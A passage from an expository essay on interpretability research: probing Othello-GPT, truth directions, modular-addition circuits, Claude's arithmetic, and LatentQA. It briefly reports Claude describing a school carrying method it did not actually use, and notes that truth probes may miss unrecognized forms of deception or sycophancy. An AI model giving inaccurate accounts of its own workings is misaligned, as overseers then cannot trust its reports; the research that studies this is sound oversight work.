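The network had learned addition twice, once for each pair. With only the weights for the first pair, it did no better than guessing on the second sum, and it could still add the second pair when those weights were removed.

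To reuse one adder, the network would have to bring both pairs into the same format and then send each result to the right output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move and transform the information. If they're right, learning a second adder was easier than learning the common format that reuse required.

They also trained a network to recognize handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. A new first layer for each task could have undone the scrambling, and the rest of the network could have worked as before. But the network mostly used new weights for each task until it ran out of free ones. When the researchers biased it towards weights that were already in use, it shared many more in its later layers, so reuse was possible but ordinary training did little to encourage it.

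These experiments concern functions, and a network can duplicate a function even if all its representations are readable. They are still evidence against the premise that networks divide into modules with common interfaces, because a main advantage of such interfaces is that they let different parts of a system share a module.

### Whether training had yet to reward the connection

A defender of the argument from learning together could reply that training had not rewarded the missing connections. This is partly right. Wang and colleagues' model learned to combine facts when its training data contained enough combinations, and larger language models may have improved for similar reasons.

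But a shared format should make some connections work before training has rewarded them. In the game with coloured shapes, a receiver that had learned the regular code could understand the message for a blue triangle at the first attempt. Training rewarded Balesni and colleagues' models for combining facts in 450 examples, and Wang and colleagues' model in many thousands. The models learned those examples but couldn't combine facts that had appeared only on their own.

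The reply is even less convincing for the network that learned addition twice. It already got both sums right, so there were no mistakes for reuse to correct, and more training of the same kind would be unlikely to merge the two adders. Weight decay might merge them, since two copies use more weights than one, but in Wang and colleagues' model it favoured a solution that still kept two copies of many facts.

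These results rule out the claim that anything one part of a network knows must be available to every other part. They also count against the strong claim that all representations must be readable by components that did not adapt to the component that wrote them. If Balesni and colleagues are right about the mismatch, the representation that lets a model say "Hay" is a counterexample, because the output layer can read it but the birthplace lookup can't.

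This still leaves room for a weaker claim, that training tends to make a representation usable by the components that need it for the training task. If so, what a network can do with a fact depends on how training used that fact. Someone who finds "John Lennon" in a model's activations has correctly identified the middle answer, but would still need a causal intervention to know whether the model is using it.

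## Othello-GPT: a board state that was readable in unexpected terms

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label, and the obvious label can be wrong. "John Lennon" was an obvious label for the middle step of the question about *Imagine*. The right labels were less obvious for Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The first labels researchers tried made its representation of the board look much harder to read than it was.

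Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model's only task was to predict the next square. It was never given the rules or a picture of the board, or told which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one of the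 four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Since only the nonlinear probe worked well, Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. This would have been a problem for the argument from learning together, because each neuron in the next layer receives the representation through a weighted sum.

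The model used the representation. Li and colleagues adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

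### Labels that depend on whose turn it is

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, but never more than 75% with the black and white ones.

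The start of a game shows why. Suppose black opens on C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White answers on C4, which turns the black disc on D4 white. The table follows five of the discs.

| Square | Colour with white to move | New label | Colour with black to move | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| D5 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| E5 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
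| E4 | White | Mine | White | Yours |
| D4 | Black | Yours | White | Yours |

The disc on D5 stays black, but its new label changes. Suppose the model encodes this disc as a number $d$, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn as a number $t$, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A black disc then gives $(d,t) = (-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$, and a white disc gives $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. Each pair adds up to $(0,0)$, so no weighted sum can be above a threshold for both black cases and below it for both white ones. The irregular code for coloured shapes defeated a single neuron in the same way. But two ReLU neurons are enough, because

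$$\text{ReLU}(d+t-1) + \text{ReLU}(-d-t-1)$$

is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had a hidden layer of such neurons, so it could do the conversion itself.

This also explains the linear probes' partial success. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about $53 + 47/2 = 76.5\%$ of the time, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

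Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the new directions by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer to change a disc. The model's predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 without the added direction. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 mistakes.

Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the later layers' task of finding legal moves. Whichever colour is moving, a square is a legal move if it is empty and a line of "your" discs leads from it to one of "mine". One set of weights can check this for both players, whereas a network that used black and white would need a version of the rule for each. The components that build the board representation also seem to distinguish the current player from the opponent, since some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier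 moves and others only to the opponent's.

The later layers could therefore read the board all along, and the linear probe failed because of the labels the researchers chose. Such a failure is weak evidence that a code is private or beyond human understanding, because the same probe might work with different labels.

Finding better labels was fairly easy here, since anyone who plays Othello thinks in terms of their own discs and the opponent's. It would be harder in a field where nobody knows what state the network should be tracking. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of the physical world with a neuron that encodes the squared distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. This code is linear for squared distance but nonlinear for distance, so someone who looked only for distance could miss it.

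### Which components need the board

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build the board while others already use it. Nanda and colleagues found that the probe directions were similar from layer to layer, and that they had to intervene on enough layers to change the predictions reliably. Both findings are consistent with many layers sharing a format.

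A network doesn't seem to need many layers to represent the board in a readable form. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe also works on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, where no later layer could have caused the first to represent the board that way.

Readers at later positions in the game may matter more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, in which training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve that position's own prediction. Probes found a much weaker representation of the board in the myopic model. Supporting the argument from learning together requires this kind of experiment, which changes which readers can influence the writer. However, the myopic model was also less stable in training and worse at predicting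 moves, so it may have learned less about the board for that reason alone.

The code for the board may also be regular in the way that the best codes in the sender-receiver games were. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state. A linear map turns the activations into a matrix $B$, and the probe scores each combination as

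$$r_s^\top B f_c.$$

This probe reached about 99% accuracy with 58% of the linear probe's parameters, and using its vectors to edit the board state changed the predicted moves with almost no errors. But most of the reduction comes from a redundancy in the linear probe, because adding the same vector to all three directions for a square never changes the probe's classification. Compared with a linear probe without that redundancy, the reduction is about 14%, which is weaker evidence that the squares share structure.

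### What a probe's accuracy can prove

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the original nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves, since a powerful enough probe could work out the position from the list of moves alone. The same probe was wrong about 25% of the time on Li and colleagues' untrained network, which partly answers the objection. But an untrained network may pass on the moves in a form that is harder for the probe to use.

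Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No pattern in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word. They defined

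$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest could learn random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe could memorize a lot.

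Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe on both tasks. A weakness of the measure is therefore that a low score may result from the representation as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly objects that random tags don't guarantee that success on the control task comes from the probe alone.

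A good control depends on the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by recognizing an activation's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

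Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet for one of the networks, a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy was the same when the network was trained on sentences that varied in tense.

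Much of the information came from word vectors taken from an earlier model. In a related experiment, accuracy fell from 82% to 61% when the network started with random word vectors instead. In an artificial task, networks also encoded properties that were only noise for that task. A representation can therefore be easy for a person to read with a probe even though no component needs it. Critics of Pope's argument usually worry about the reverse case.

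### Changing a representation to test what it does

Removing information is one way to test whether a network uses it. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted it for one such disc, the model mostly predicted the moves that would have been legal if the disc had not flipped. It made 0.49 mistakes on average, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

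Removal tests can overstate a direction's importance, because taking it out may damage something else that overlaps with it. They can also understate it, because later layers may restore what the researchers removed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer flipped it back. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers.

A more demanding test starts with a guess about the whole algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for the variables of a proposed algorithm in a network's activations:

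1. Write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Rotate the activations, copy the numbers assigned to one variable from the source to the base, and rotate back.
4. Compare the network's new output with the algorithm's output after the same exchange.
5. Use gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the two agree most often, without changing the network.

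Their example is a network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden activations are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The proposed algorithm keeps the two inputs separate and combines them at the end. Let the base be $(0,1)$ and the source $(1,1)$. If the first neuron carried the first input, copying its activation from the source should change the answer to "true". But the sum becomes $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, and the answer stays "false".

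The hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back makes the first number equal to the first input. Copying that number and rotating the result forward again gives $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. The algorithm was right, and the only mistake was assuming that each variable had its own neuron.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With the best rotation, the network's output agreed with that of the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results, in 100% of exchanges. When they assigned the variables to individual neurons, agreement was at most 73%, with 50% expected by chance.

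The method also showed that a version of the language model BERT had stored two words side by side, in a representation that had seemed to researchers to encode whether one word implied the other, as "taxi" implies "car". A further search split this representation almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word.

A flexible enough search can appear to find an algorithm in a network that doesn't implement it. Geiger and colleagues noticed this with untrained networks, where very large hidden layers raised agreement with the algorithm above chance. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search can use any reversible function instead of a rotation, it can match almost any network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. They also matched untrained language models to an algorithm for working out which of two people in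 a sentence receives something, even though the models couldn't do this task.

Even with interventions, researchers therefore still have to specify the reader, which was also the point of defining usable information. In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe was about as accurate with the labels "black" and "white" as a linear probe was with "mine" and "yours". Researchers could tell which labels were closer to the model's own code only by restricting the probe to weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler functions became sufficient as training progressed, which suggests that training makes some variables easier for simple readers to use.

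### Whether Othello-GPT has a model of the game

Many researchers describe Othello-GPT's representation of the board as a world model, meaning an internal representation of whatever produced the data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a compelling example. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard report that they recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and that the models learned very similar features.

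The case against is that the model may not always rely on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the model may use simpler rules that need only part of the board. It still used the board late in the game, since changing a disc then altered the predictions as expected.

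The training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on real championship games. Unlike the version trained on random games, it could treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves and hold a decodable board, both almost perfectly, while probably memorizing patterns in the moves. But about 5% of the top predictions from Li and colleagues' championship model were illegal, and their best probe misread 9% of squares. The model was also trained on only about 112,000 games, so the failure may be better evidence of limited data than of how much a readable board is worth.

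The version trained on random games also has flaws. Cao and colleagues report that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7% near the end. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% because theirs counts only the top prediction.

The way the model computes the board is less tidy than the board representation itself. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the model updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Cao and colleagues also cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which traced one update to a neuron that responds to a flanking move and flips the trapped discs. This resembles what Ruthenis expected of networks in general, that components share a common format though their internal workings may be ad hoc. Someone who reads the board learns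 what the components exchange, but not most of the rules that produce it.

### Probes for truth

Othello has agreed rules, so researchers can generate as many correctly labelled boards as they like. Properties such as truthfulness are harder to probe for, because a probe trained on one kind of true statement may rely on something that other kinds don't share.

Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this reversal in probes trained on simple factual statements. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on the same kind of statement with a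 "not" in it. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

This may be another case of a wrong label. If the early layers represent whether the things in a sentence belong together, as Paris and France do, that representation would match the sentence's truth only when the sentence doesn't contain "not". A probe for truth would then fail on negated sentences, much as the probe for black discs failed whenever the turn changed.

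Other studies disagree about how well truth probes transfer:

- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally failed on new tasks and that most pairs of probe directions were nearly at right angles. It counts any cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which includes angles as small as 60 degrees.
- *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on factual statements did better on exam-style questions than probes trained on those questions.
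- *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the training data made a large difference. Probes trained on definitions of words, which cover many topics, transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps reconcile these results. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth. But a probe trained on cases where the expected behaviour was to lie scored only 0.28 on those five types, and one trained on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also failed to transfer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so the model does have directions that work for all of them. Finding such a direction required labelled examples of each kind, and researchers wouldn't have those for a form of deception they hadn't yet recognized.

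## Modular addition: a working code that people did not expect

The labels that finally worked for Othello-GPT were familiar to anyone who plays the game. Small networks trained on modular addition, a simple kind of arithmetic, learned a much less obvious code.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. A 12-hour clock has a modulus of 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Most people would work this out by adding 9 and 5 and subtracting 12.

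In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network soon memorized the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, which is another case of grokking.

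### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the network's weights and activations:

1. The embedding places each number at an angle on a circle and stores the angle's cosine and sine.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two numbers' cosines and sines into those of the summed angle.
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer, and the closest one gets the highest score.

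The second step uses two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. For 9 + 5, the angles are 270° and 150°, so the embedding stores $(0, -1)$ for 9 and $(-0.87, 0.5)$ for 5. The identities give

$$\cos = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \sin = (-1)\times(-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87.$$

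These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. No step subtracts 12, because 420° is in the same place as 60°.

To score an answer $C$, the output weights multiply the two cosines, multiply the two sines, and add the two products. The sum equals the cosine of the difference between the angles. The right answer, 2, scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.87 \times 0.87 = 1$. The wrong answer 3, at 90°, scores $0.5 \times 0 + 0.87 \times 1 = 0.87$, only 0.13 lower.

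On a second circle, where each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, neighbouring hours are far apart. Adding the scores from both circles therefore separates the answers better than the first circle alone.

| Answer to 9 + 5 | Score on the first circle | Score on the second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the next-highest answers, now 4 and 12, has grown from 0.13 to 1. The network with modulus 113 used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency $k$, moving from one number to the next takes $k/113$ of a full turn.

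### Evidence that the network uses the circles

A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, revealed the circles. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those. It seems that the embedding writes the sixth but hardly any other component reads it.

The five frequencies also appeared in the neurons and the output weights. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's activation. These neurons affected the answer only through the sine and cosine of their own frequency. The network therefore does an almost separate calculation for each circle and combines the results only when the output weights add up the scores.

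Ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each frequency, carried the sines and cosines of the summed angles. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network needed anything else. The loss in the table measures error, and guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
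| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, so the rest of the activations was slightly harmful noise. This is one of the most complete accounts of a learned code among the cases, because it covers the embedding, the computation and the readout.

It isn't clear that the need for parts to read each other produced this code. The circles grew stronger over thousands of passes while the network still relied on memorized answers. Weight decay then removed those answers, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalized. So pressure toward small weights seems to have contributed much to producing the code, at least when training data was limited.

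### A different algorithm for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and called the algorithm above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other. An attention head can do this, unlike a weighted sum, because it multiplies the information it copies by attention weights that also depend on the input.

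Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention weights were fixed. It also represented numbers as points on circles, but added them using an algorithm they call the Pizza, which needs only absolute values. ReLU neurons can easily compute these, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

The Pizza starts by averaging the two points. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the average of $(0,-1)$ and $(-0.87, 0.5)$ is $(-0.43, -0.25)$, a point inside the circle at an angle of 210°. This is half of 420°. For every pair that adds up to 2 o'clock, the average lies somewhere on the same line through the centre, as if all those pairs belonged to the same two opposite slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle gives the answer, and absolute values can do this approximately. If the average is $(x, y)$, one version computes

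$$\left(|x| - |y|,\; \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (0.18,\, 0.35).$$

This point is at about 63°, close enough to 60° that 2 o'clock has the highest score, 0.40, compared with 0.35 for 3 o'clock and 0.34 for 1 o'clock. The trained networks used a more complicated version of the same idea.

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 9 and 3 are opposite, so their average is at the centre. The average of 10 and 4 is there too, although the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 2. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. The network compensated by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. With only one circle left in its embedding, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and with three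 circles 91.4%. The network that used the Clock reached 100% with three.

A network's design affected which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input, and found that the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as this dependence increased. In wider networks, the change occurred at a greater dependence. Some networks may combine the two algorithms.

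### How much this supports one natural format

Modular addition should be a favourable case for the hope that networks converge on a natural format. The task has an exact, noise-free structure, and that structure is circular, because adding 1 to a number 113 times returns the same number. In this sense the circles are a feature of the task, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images, also learned periodic features and combined them through the same identities when it had to add numbers shown as pictures.

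But the structure doesn't determine the rest of the code. Since 113 is prime, a frequency of 14 suits the task as well as a frequency of 15, just as rotating a code doesn't change what a network can compute. The Clock and the Pizza also show that different algorithms can read the same representation. Finding the circles in the embedding would have been enough to identify the code for single numbers, but not the algorithm that used it.

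Many networks didn't use clean circles. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy on new sums, only 34% of those with one layer counted as circular, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged their numbers in patterns such as lines and three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these patterns unexplained. Their threshold for calling a network circular was strict, so some of the others may have been nearly circular. They also deliberately varied the design of the networks, which probably increased the variety of codes.

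*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract description that might cover several of these solutions. The paper reviews earlier work in which simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The abstract description would show a person what the networks have in common, but it wouldn't let one network read another's activations, because that depends on details it leaves out.

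### What people needed to decipher it

The algorithm is easy to follow once explained, since anyone who can read a clock has seen numbers placed on a circle. But as a computer program, it would be harder to understand than the usual one, which adds two numbers and takes the remainder. The researchers had to do a lot of manual work to decipher it, even though the network had one layer and 512 neurons and they knew the right answer for every possible input.

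Researchers also needed suitable mathematics to understand what the networks were doing, as modular multiplication shows. Networks learn this task too, but earlier analyses found that they used all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those analyses got this result because they used a Fourier transform designed for addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding on a clock whose numbers are in a different order.

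With a modulus of 7, for example, the clock would have six positions, numbered 0 to 5, holding the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 in that order. Each number after the first is the remainder when three times the previous number is divided by 7. To multiply 6 by 4, the network adds their positions, 3 and 4. The total, 7, is one place past a full turn of six, so the answer is the number at position 1, which is 3. This is correct because 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3.

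As with the black and white labels for Othello, the code looked complicated until someone described it in the right terms. Mathematicians had worked out the right transform long before. If a network used a structure that nobody had studied, its activations might look just as messy.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three of them on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without a modulus. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

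They found that the models represent a number $a$ through its size and its position on four circles, which they call a generalized helix:

$$\Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

The period $T$ is how far one can count before returning to the same place. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 is in the same position as 6, 16 and 26, so this circle encodes the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. To add 36 and 59, a model can add the angles on each circle. The result is at position 5 on the circle with period 10, which gives the last digit, and at position 95 on the circle with period 100.

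To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with the wrong number, replaced the activations for that number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They inserted the real activations for the right number, a nine-number helix fitted to those activations, or a nine-number summary of them that doesn't assume any particular shape.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | General summary |
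|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix had some effect on every task, which fits the idea that one representation serves many purposes. The general summary did better on the last three, so those tasks probably depend on information about the numbers that the helix leaves out.

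In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads copies the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark see this as a form of the Clock, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that this step uses the same identities as the Clock. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues explain arithmetic in these models through many heuristics that particular neurons carry out, rather than a single algorithm. Both accounts could be partly right, since the neurons that build the helix might each follow a simple rule.

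It is uncertain why a language model would use circles when it could just add sizes. Kantamneni and Tegmark think circles make the result more precise, much as written digits are more precise than a slide rule. If so, the code is useful for the same reason decimal digits are, and its periods of 10 and 100 probably come from the way people write numbers.

### What Claude does and what it says it does

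Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds along two paths, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One path estimates the size of the sum, while the other computes its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the first path puts the answer near 92 and the second finds that it ends in 5, which together give 95. This would fit a number code like the helix, with the numbers' sizes feeding the first path and their last digits the second, though the two studies used different models and methods.

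Part of the second path responds to pairs of numbers in which one ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it is also active outside arithmetic problems. For example, it is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 because the volumes are numbered from 1959. When researchers replaced this part's activity with the activity for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude therefore reuses the same representation in very different contexts, unlike the network that learned addition twice.

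When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Nothing in training required Claude's explanation to match the method it used.

The components of a network can use each other's outputs without any of them representing how the whole calculation works, so a model's account of its own method is poor evidence about its code. Claude could report the number of characters in a line when a question called for it, but that number was the value of a variable. To describe its method for adding, Claude would have to explain several components and how they work together.

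Anthropic's researchers found the real method with tools that capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Understanding their output takes a person a few hours for a prompt of tens of words.

### When several explanations fit

The discovery of the Pizza raises the possibility that a convincing explanation of a network is wrong or is only one of several that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

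Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in a circuit as logical steps, such as "both inputs are true", and found 25 interpretations that matched the activations exactly.

Another approach is to begin with an algorithm and search for its variables in the network, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms:

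- Check whether at least one input is true, check whether they are not both true, and answer "true" if both checks succeed.
- Check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is, and answer "true" if either check succeeds.

The algorithms give the same answers but use different intermediate variables. Both passed the test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their variables to groups of neurons so that changing the neurons had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. This search only had to choose among groups of neurons in a tiny network, unlike the searches that could match almost any algorithm to a network by using arbitrary reversible functions.

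Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Any explanation that makes correct predictions may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but someone who wants to know what its representations mean needs a way to choose between explanations, such as stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

Modular addition shows why additional evidence helps. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, the Clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in the network's scores. A researcher who tried only that formula might have taken this as rough confirmation that the network used the Clock algorithm. The Pizza formula explained 99%, and it also correctly predicted that the network would be less confident about pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Researchers could make this comparison only because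 someone had thought of a second algorithm to test.

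## Networks trained to put another network's activations into words

Anthropic's researchers needed specialized tools and a lot of manual work to find out how Claude adds two numbers, but people may not have to do all of this work themselves. If the parts of a network can read a representation, a language model should be able to learn to read it too, and then explain it in English. This is probably the best reply to critics who say that a code can be useful to every part of a network and still mean nothing to a person.

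Pan, Chen and Steinhardt turned the idea into a training method in *LatentQA* (2024):

1. Run a target model on a text, and record its activation at one layer and token.
2. Write a question about the activation in English, with a placeholder where the activation should go.
3. Give the question to a second language model, usually a copy of the target, and insert the activation at the placeholder.
4. Compare the answer with the correct one, and adjust the second model's weights. The target stays unchanged.
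5. After training, ask about activations whose content nobody knows.

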